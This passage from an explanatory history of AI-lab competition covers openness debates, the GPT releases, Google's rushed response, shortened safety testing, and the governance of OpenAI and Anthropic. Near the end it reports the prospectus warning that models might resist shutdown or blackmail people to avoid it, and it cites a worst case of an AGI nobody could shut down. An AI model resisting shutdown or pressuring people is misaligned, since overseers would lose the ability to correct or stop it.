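| Data | Much the same, with added concerns about privacy; many data sets are useful for only one application |
| Safety methods | Good, as long as they don't give away too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may get worse |
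| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, and may help rivals to trust one another |

Bostrom thought almost any form of openness would be useful in the short term. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so giving it away lets more people benefit at little extra cost. He expected the immediate effect to be small, because leading developers already published most of their work.

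Over a somewhat longer period, openness might reduce the reward for research, since a company that has to give its ideas away can't charge as much for them. But companies have other reasons to publish. They can sell services that go with free software, or profit from a head start while others are still copying. Being open also helps them hire, because researchers like to publish to advance their careers. Bostrom's best guess was that a company choosing to be more open would speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm in these early years.

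His view changed when he considered superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data. More developers will then be close to the front, and the leader will have a shorter lead.

The leader may need its lead for safety work. Bostrom imagined a developer that can finish its control methods only once the rest of its system works, which takes another six months. With an eight-month lead, it finishes two months ahead. With a two-month lead, a competitor will have a working system four months before the leader's is safe, and may switch it on without the same precautions. Agreeing to wait also gets harder as the number of competitors grows, because any one of them can refuse. A lead also matters if the safe version of an AI is slower than the unsafe one. A developer that is well ahead can still use the slower version,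 but one in a close race may lose by doing so.

This argument is strongest if the crucial safety work has to come last. If developers could do most of it in advance, a short lead would matter less. Bostrom made his example conditional on the work having to come last, and didn't claim to know whether it does.

He also gave reasons to want openness late in the race. Outsiders may notice risks that the builders have missed, since it is easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and preventing that was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for existing. Competitors who are confident of sharing in those benefits have less reason to rush.

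Openness could also change which kind of developer wins. Bostrom gave a deliberately simple example in which building AI requires several key ideas. Suppose five are needed, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each in time. If everyone works in secret, a group of ten such researchers is about 11,700 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If everyone shares ideas and only the last is missing, the group's advantage falls to roughly ten to one. Openness therefore helps small teams if the missing piece is an idea, but it helps whoever owns the most chips if computing power is the deciding factor.

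Bostrom's overall conclusion depends on whose interests count. He thought openness about science and code near the end of AI development would probably do more harm than good if the aim is to reduce the risk to humanity's whole future. The balance might be different for people alive today, who would gain from getting AI's benefits sooner and having them widely shared. Theorists have not settled the question, and at least one economic model from 2026 gives the opposite result on openness and risk.

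A company could compromise by publishing early and stopping later, since anything published long before advanced AI would probably have spread anyway by the time the race was close. Sutskever had proposed much the same for OpenAI in 2016. But Bostrom noticed that this compromise weakens one of the main reasons for being open. If a company can stop sharing at any time, its current openness doesn't commit it to sharing advanced AI later.

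Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, replied to Bostrom's analysis before its journal publication. She wanted companies to agree on guidelines for what to share. She thought papers and data were safer to release than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. A developer might also publish the code that defines an AI's goal but withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving it, so that the public could judge the goal without being able to build the system. Her worst case was the release of all the code needed to run an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could then use it and nobody could easily shut it down.

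Neither Bostrom's categories nor Krakovna's include a model's trained parameters, which people now argue about most. Releasing the parameters is closest to Krakovna's worst case, but a competitor that gets only the parameters doesn't learn exactly how to make the next model.

### When companies might cooperate

In *Racing to the Precipice*, reducing enmity is one of the few ways to make a close race safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, looked for others in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that AI companies may face a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

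They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Two hypothetical labs illustrate these conditions. Both would prefer to test every new model for eight weeks.

- **High trust.** Each lab expects the other to do the tests.
- **Shared upside.** Both gain a lot if they both test.
- **Low exposure.** A lab that tests alone doesn't lose much.
- **Low advantage.** A lab that skips the tests while the other does them doesn't gain much.
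- **Shared downside.** Both suffer badly if neither tests.

Several of these conditions correspond to parts of the earlier model. Low enmity gives teams a shared upside, and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone is a shared downside. A long lead reduces the leader's exposure, since the leader can spend eight weeks on testing and still be first. Trust has no counterpart, because each team in the model does what is best for itself given what the others do. The conditions are useful because a company or a government can try to change them. For instance, if large customers refused to buy untested models, a lab would gain less by skipping the tests.

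Askell and colleagues suggested four ways to improve the conditions: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the companies' work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. None of this requires the companies to stop competing, since they could agree to run the same tests and still compete on everything else. But the agreement would have to be about safety, because competition law bars companies from colluding against their customers, for example by fixing prices.

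Askell and colleagues also considered why the same race doesn't ruin other industries. Drug companies want to be first to market too, but regulators, lawsuits and customers who care about safety make it unprofitable to let safety fall below a certain minimum. They thought this minimum was lower for AI, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and partly because many of the people it could harm aren't customers. If that is right, competition is dangerous mainly where the rules are weak, and better rules might reduce the danger even if the companies' feelings about one another don't change.

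Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admitted might not be true. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the first company. The race may also have no end. If companies are only trying to stay ahead from one year to the next, no single loss is final, but the pressure to compete never stops. Askell and colleagues noted that endless research races tend to turn into monopolies, and that a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to give up safety for speed.

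The paper assumes that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful. That is plausible, but employees of an AI company have an obvious reason to believe it. If some companies think the risks are small, they disagree with the others about the facts. That isn't a collective action problem, and more trust won't resolve it.

### The harm of calling it a race

The idea of an AI race may itself be a misconception. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the danger of describing AI development as a race from the danger of actually having one. They recognised that the language reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China's announced aim to lead the world in AI. They worried that both the language and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict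 more likely. They asked what researchers could do about this, and looked for ways to talk about AI that would encourage collaboration.

The earlier models suggest how words alone could do this. A company that keeps hearing that the winner will take everything may mind losing more, which raises its enmity. If it also hears that rivals are right behind, it will underestimate its lead. And if it believes the finish is near, it will expect a small advantage to be decisive. In these models, each of these beliefs leads to less safety, whether or not it is true. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued similarly about countries that the real danger was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems.

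It is much harder to show that race talk has changed what anyone did. Musk cited China's plans in 2017 as another reason for OpenAI to change course, but he and his co-founders already wanted more money and more chips. Calling the contest something else would not remove the profits, the competing offers to researchers or the fear of what a rival might do with AGI. Race talk probably does most harm when it exaggerates how close the rivals are, because a company that believed it would give up safety work it had time to do.

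## 2019 to 2024: Frontier models become closed commercial products

In 2018, AI researchers usually published enough about a new language model for others to rebuild it. By March 2023, OpenAI would not say how large its best model was. The change came over three releases, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and OpenAI gave a different explanation for each.

### GPT-2: fear of misuse

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs on popular subjects. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam.

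OpenAI admitted that other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that hinting at dangers without supporting evidence was also risky.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. This became known as a "staged release", but according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the plan only in May, when it revised its earlier stance. OpenAI (2024) later wrote to a US government agency that it had "opted to experiment with" a staged release, which makes the original decision sound more planned than it was.

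By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Cornell researchers had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from *The New York Times*. Programs for detecting machine-written text were less than 96% accurate, and OpenAI thought they needed to be at least 99.9% accurate. These results made the company more cautious, but it saw no significant misuse and released the full model.

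The documents support the view that OpenAI really held GPT-2 back because it feared misuse. OpenAI had no product to protect, and it gave the model away nine months later. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the replications had already made keeping GPT-2 secret less valuable, and OpenAI set up its capped-profit company only a month after the announcement. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, Altman said that the model was probably safe but nobody knew it at the time, and that he regretted some of the language OpenAI had used.

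### GPT-3: money and control

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to it through an API but did not release the parameters. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so expensive to run that few small companies could have used it on their own machines. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

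The cost of running GPT-3 explains why a paid interface was useful, but not why OpenAI withheld the parameters, since it could have offered both. The worry about misuse fits OpenAI's practice of reviewing each customer's application before it went live, and its later work with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that it could not have disrupted the hackers if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

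In September, Microsoft (2020), which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" in its notice the same day and stressed that other customers would keep access to the API. Concern about misuse alone doesn't easily explain an exclusive licence, because OpenAI could have licensed the model to several companies it trusted. Exclusivity makes more sense as something a large investor would pay for.

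OpenAI still published a detailed paper on how it had built GPT-3. The product was closed, but most of the method was not.

### GPT-4: competition comes first

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped publishing the details of its methods. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation, training methods and the make-up of its data. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" and did not say which mattered more.

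Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quoted Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying the next day that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same. This is good evidence about motive because he said it at the time and competition was a less flattering reason than safety.

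He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." In 2016 he had told Musk that OpenAI should eventually share less because an unscrupulous developer might use its research. By 2023 the more pressing reason was that other companies would use it.

Outsiders complained that they could no longer check OpenAI's work. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data went into a model to work out where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might have been trained without snow. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid copyright lawsuits over its training data. Sutskever answered that data is technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for the same reason it kept the number of parameters secret. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether the data included pirated material.

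On 31 January 2025, after DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He also said that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing course wasn't its top priority, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*.

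### How closure protects a lead

Keeping a model's parameters secret protects the current product, because a competitor with a copy could immediately start selling the model without paying to train it. Companies also make their next model harder to match by keeping the method secret, since a competitor that knew only the method would have to pay for its own training run but could use the method to build something better.

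*Publication decisions for large language models*, a 2022 study, estimates how much each kind of secret was worth in the case of GPT-3. It examines two attempts to reproduce the model, GPT-NeoX-20B by the volunteer group EleutherAI and OPT-175B by Meta. The hyperparameters in the table below are the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step.

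| What OpenAI did | Project | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published GPT-3's hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two weeks faster | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Withheld the training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months slower | 1 to 6 months |
| Withheld the training code | OPT-175B | Two weeks slower | 1 to 6 weeks |

A lack of large data sets, and of code to prepare them, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by perhaps another four weeks. These are one researcher's guesses, with wide ranges, but they suggest that secrecy slowed volunteers much more than a large company with experienced engineers. This matters for the race between frontier labs because each lab's closest rivals are the companies best able to work out what it keeps secret.

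The study also argued that publishing the parameters had done little to speed up the leading labs. Open models comparable to GPT-3 took about two years to appear, and by then Google and DeepMind had built better ones. Details of the method mattered more. Knowing the hyperparameters saved an imitator about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000 for a model like GPT-3. Even so, labs nearly always published them, probably because good researchers wanted others to be able to check their work. The study gave a 70% chance that the top three developers would be more closed, on average, in every later year than they were in 2022. A few months later, OpenAI withheld even the hyperparameters for GPT-4.

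In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, so keeping models closed should make a race safer by helping the leader stay ahead. But it could also increase enmity between companies, because rivals would expect to be shut out of the leader's discoveries.

### How it leaks

Closed companies lose knowledge when their staff leave. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's original announcement of GPT-2, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. They couldn't take model parameters with them, but they knew how to train large models and which ideas were worth trying.

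Published ideas also spread to competitors. Google researchers described the Transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built every GPT model on it. Five years later, Google was trying to catch up with an OpenAI product based on Google's own research. Even the GPT-4 report revealed that OpenAI had accurately predicted some of the model's results from smaller models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less. Rivals could learn from this that a large training run is a safer investment than it looks, though not how to do one.

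Anyone who can use a closed model can collect its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 a team at Stanford paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples and used them to turn a small version of Meta's Llama into a passable assistant. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such imitations picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation on a larger scale may work better. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude.

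A company can reduce this leak by showing customers less. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI hid the full working and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek showed its model's working a few months later. Altman told Stratechery that users loved this, and that he thought OpenAI's secrecy had left room for DeepSeek's success.

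Closure can't hide that a product works and that people want it, and ChatGPT made both obvious.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman introduced it that day as "an early demo" and "very much a research release", in posts that Willison collected. OpenAI showed little sign of trying to start a race. Brockman told Forbes a few months later that nobody at OpenAI had been very impressed with the chatbot, and the company had planned to shelve it.

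There are two accounts of why OpenAI changed its mind. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023, citing people with knowledge of the company, that its leaders feared a rival would release a chatbot first and told staff in mid-November 2022 to get one out quickly. Altman said in 2025 that GPT-4 was already finished, but that launching it together with a chat interface would have shocked the public too much, so he wanted to release the interface first with an older model.

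Both may be true. The newspaper's account is closer to the events but relies on unnamed people, while Altman was recalling a decision from more than two years earlier and had reason to present it favorably. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI launched the product partly out of fear of companies like Google, and the product then alarmed Google.

### Google's "code red"

Google had described its own conversational model, LaMDA, in January 2022 but had not released it. *Publication decisions for large language models* reports that Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, gave ethical concerns as the most important reason. She admitted this could sound like public relations, but believed her managers were genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands.

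Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had redirected several teams to respond to ChatGPT, according to a memo and an audio recording obtained by the newspaper. In January 2023, the newspaper described a slide presentation outlining Google's plans to show more than 20 new products that year and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google also wanted a "green lane" to speed up product approvals by its fairness and ethics reviewers.

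These are the best documents on whether one company made another hurry, because Google's managers were explaining themselves to their own staff at the time. The managers wanted to move faster and accept more risk because of a competitor's product, which fits the definition of racing. But the threat they described was to Google's search business, and they don't seem to have been worried about who would build AGI first.

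Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. Only selected testers could use Bard, and an advertisement showed it making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

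Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April, from interviews and internal messages, that the manager in charge of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed the team's concerns and her own to a group of senior executives, and that they had approved a limited launch. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, Google launched Bard despite the reviewers' doubts.

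Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain later the same month. Pichai said in his announcement that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The announcement is good evidence that Google wanted to speed up, but weaker evidence of why, because he did not mention OpenAI.

In October 2025 Pichai recalled that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have released a chatbot a few months later, because its own version still had too many problems. If he is right, competition brought Google's launch forward by only a few months. But he was speaking from memory, and his account makes Google look both careful and nearly ready.

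### OpenAI asks what GPT-4 will do to the race

While Google was hurrying, OpenAI was studying whether launching GPT-4 would lead to racing, lower safety standards and a faster arrival of advanced AI. It had finished training the model in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks. In the card, OpenAI called these worries "acceleration risk" and gave them as one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch (eight in some copies of the card).

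OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing GPT-4's launch date, publicity or sales method would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, without waiting the further six months. It gave a live demonstration online, and Microsoft revealed that Bing had already been using the model for five weeks. OpenAI gave no direct reason for rejecting the delay. It wrote that it had learned from recent launches that keeping publicity quiet has limited effect when a new ability is easy for people to use. ChatGPT fits that description very well, though OpenAI didn't name it.

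In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely increase demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed factors that could speed up development further, such as government innovation policies and scientists sharing know-how.

OpenAI called its methods experimental. It published neither the forecasters' numbers nor the signs of acceleration they were asked about, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to slow rivals by a week or a year. Nobody can check the forecast either, because OpenAI never tried the delay. Google was already in a hurry by March, so waiting may have achieved less than it would have before ChatGPT. The study does show that OpenAI knew its launch might speed up its competitors and had been told of a way to reduce the effect.

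That doesn't prove OpenAI was rushing. Altman recalled that in November 2022 OpenAI planned to launch GPT-4 the following January. If so, the model came out later than planned, even though ChatGPT's success had given OpenAI a strong commercial reason to hurry.

### The letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They said the labs were in an "out-of-control race". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they called on governments to impose it if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly.

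The letter quoted *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI had written a month earlier that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The signatories replied that this point had come.

No leading company paused. Google said in May that its next model, Gemini, was in training. Musk had registered his own AI company two weeks before the letter's date, and it released its first model in November. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was describing OpenAI's existing plans rather than agreeing to a pause, and he thought the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed.

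Some of the companies' leaders may have thought that a model slightly better than GPT-4 wasn't dangerous, so we can't conclude that all the companies wanted to stop but were too afraid of one another. Still, the letter didn't solve the collective action problem. It called for a pause that everyone could verify, but there was no agreed way to verify one, and a company that stopped alone would have lost ground to the rest.

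### Nine days of testing

The clearest report from these years of a rival's schedule shortening safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to launch before the conference and gave safety staff nine days for testing. It also reported that staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. *The Washington Post* had reported in July that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners on safety.

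These reports come from unnamed employees and appeared months after the launch, so they are weaker evidence than Google's slides, but they are more specific about what was lost. The nine days are not directly comparable with the six months for GPT-4, because those six months covered much more than one set of tests and GPT-4 was a bigger advance over OpenAI's earlier releases. The deadline matters more than the number of days. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI chose the date to upstage Google, and the testing had to fit into the time left.

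## 2019 to 2026: From nonprofit to listed company

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when the company gave its safety staff nine days to test GPT-4o. The founders had chosen this structure so that investors could fund the company without deciding how to use its technology. Anthropic's founders later set up a different structure for much the same purpose.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI needed billions that donors weren't giving, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited how much they could get back. If it had become an ordinary company and sold shares, the shareholders would have owned everything it ever earned, including any profits from AGI.

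Under a cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $1 billion would keep the first $100 billion the stake earned, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. If the stake earned $150 billion, $50 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit kept control, as OpenAI explained in its announcement that March. Only a minority of its directors could own a stake in the company at one time, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

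The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and by 2021 Altman was describing them as "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. With a cap of nine times, the same $1 billion could return at most $9 billion. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

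Caps this generous matter only if a company succeeds enormously. Below the limit, investors gain from every extra dollar of profit, so they have the usual reasons to want products released quickly. Khosla Ventures put $50 million into the first round, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), and could have made $5 billion before the cap limited its return. The cap was a rule about who would own the proceeds of AGI, and it did little to reduce commercial pressure during development.

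Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it made, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. Fourteen months later, OpenAI gave Microsoft the exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI may have thought this served the mission, but by then it also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, which made it harder to refuse.

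### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI after disagreements over safety and started their own company in January 2021. It was a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013, and it had no nonprofit parent.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the shareholders' interests, the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's purpose is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

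Only shareholders who hold 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue the board for neglecting the purpose. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Someone harmed by one of its models could sue over the harm, but not over the neglected purpose. The form therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but barely obliges them to. A board that hurried would also be fairly safe in court if it had considered all three interests and its members had no personal stake in the decision.

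Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make up for some of this. Its five trustees have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it could choose would grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, until it reached a majority.

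A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority would grow over time, since a firm commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, objected that investors might overrule the trustees. Fortune (2026) reported that academics who later compared Anthropic with OpenAI saw the same weakness but still preferred Anthropic's structure.

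If nobody could overrule the trustees, five people without a stake in the company could ruin it through bad judgement. But investors would be most likely to overrule them when the trustees were costing investors a lot of money, which is also when the trust would be doing what Anthropic created it to do.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Four of its six directors, including Sutskever, had decided that he was "not consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and the investors had no vote.

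Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offers unless the board resigned. By the end of 21 November, Altman had agreed terms for his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The employees had reasons to want Altman back. Many seem to have trusted him, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it had fired him. They also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The nonprofit formally controlled the company, but the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in computers that belonged to Microsoft, which could stop providing them.

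The evidence is mixed on whether profit won out over safety in the episode. A law firm's review found in 2024 that the dismissal hadn't come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman was back in charge by then. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board didn't have enough information to judge whether OpenAI was moving too fast.

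Toner had also annoyed Altman with a research paper that she and colleagues published a month before the dismissal. They praised Anthropic for holding back Claude and contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT. *The New York Times* reported that Altman had told her the paper was damaging to OpenAI. A director with no duty to investors should be free to criticise her own company in public and praise its rival, though an ordinary board would probably not have tolerated it.

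### OpenAI removes the cap

The cap became more of a problem for investors as OpenAI grew. If its first backers bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, then without later dilution their holdings would have reached the cap at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI passed in 2025. New investors wanted ordinary shares, and a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year.

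OpenAI first wanted to end the nonprofit's control but gave that up in May 2025. In October it completed a compromise with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company became a public benefit corporation with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Its stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

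Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example that ignores employees' shares, OpenAI has a single investor, who put in $1 billion under the 100-times cap.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
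| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares at anything below about $135 billion and worse above it. The real figures would differ because OpenAI had many investors with different caps, but either way the nonprofit gave up most of its claim to the extreme success that the cap was for in exchange for a share of ordinary success. New investment has since reduced its holding to 22.5%.

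The compromise also included a safety rule. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters, CNA reported. On paper, that is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model over security concerns. The rule may have made that decision easier, although a company with any legal form might have wanted to avoid another security scandal.

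One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a good price.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In his lawsuit, Musk argued that OpenAI's founders had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business that made them rich. He asked for as much as $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

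The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that both periods had run out before he filed in 2024. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its findings.

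Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip that question if they found that the claims were filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). So the case didn't settle whether a nonprofit may turn itself into a commercial company in this way. Musk said he would appeal but had not formally done so by October.

Claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law are still before the court. Musk and his AI company allege that OpenAI stopped its investors from backing rivals, and that its exclusive arrangements with Microsoft over licences and computing power shut competitors out. The judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding and appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. OpenAI's best evidence that it did nothing anticompetitive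 is the same vigorous rivalry that worries people who fear an AI race.

OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk did have a commercial motive. He had founded his own AI company the year before he sued, and he admitted at the trial that it had partly used distillation from OpenAI's models to train its chatbot. That motive did not make his argument wrong, but the court never decided whether the argument was good because he had sued after the time limit.

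### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, published a version on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Its shares rose 17% to $97 on the first day. Including the private sale, Anthropic raised more than SpaceX, which raised about $86 billion in June.

The public may now buy Anthropic's shares but has almost no say in running it. Its board will have seven directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three of them directly. Shareholders elect another three, but the founders control that vote through a special share. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

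If the trustees believed Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model and wanted to replace its chief executive, their three directors would need one more vote. If the seventh director disagreed with them, they could not install someone else without the founders' help. At OpenAI in 2023, four directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval. Anthropic's trust has less power than that board had, although a dismissal the founders accepted would be much more likely to last.

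The founders vote among themselves on how to use their share, so four of the seven can decide for the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where the listing concentrated power in Musk alone. Amodei and three other founders could choose to rush AI development or stop it, and outside shareholders couldn't prevent them.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. He thought the trustees looked well suited to governing a company but not to judging AI safety. He also pointed out that Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. This removes one worry about the original trust, that these two large investors, which sell AI themselves,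 could vote to abolish it.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is better evidence of a company's views than a speech, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of to protect against such lawsuits, so the length of the 93-page risk section in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of the company's views.

*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 42 mentions of Anthropic's public purpose. The company says it can't promise to achieve that purpose, and warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The written warning is useful because shareholders who later complain about a delayed model will have been told of this risk.

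Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to avoid it. It plans to use its own models to build better ones, and admits that new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

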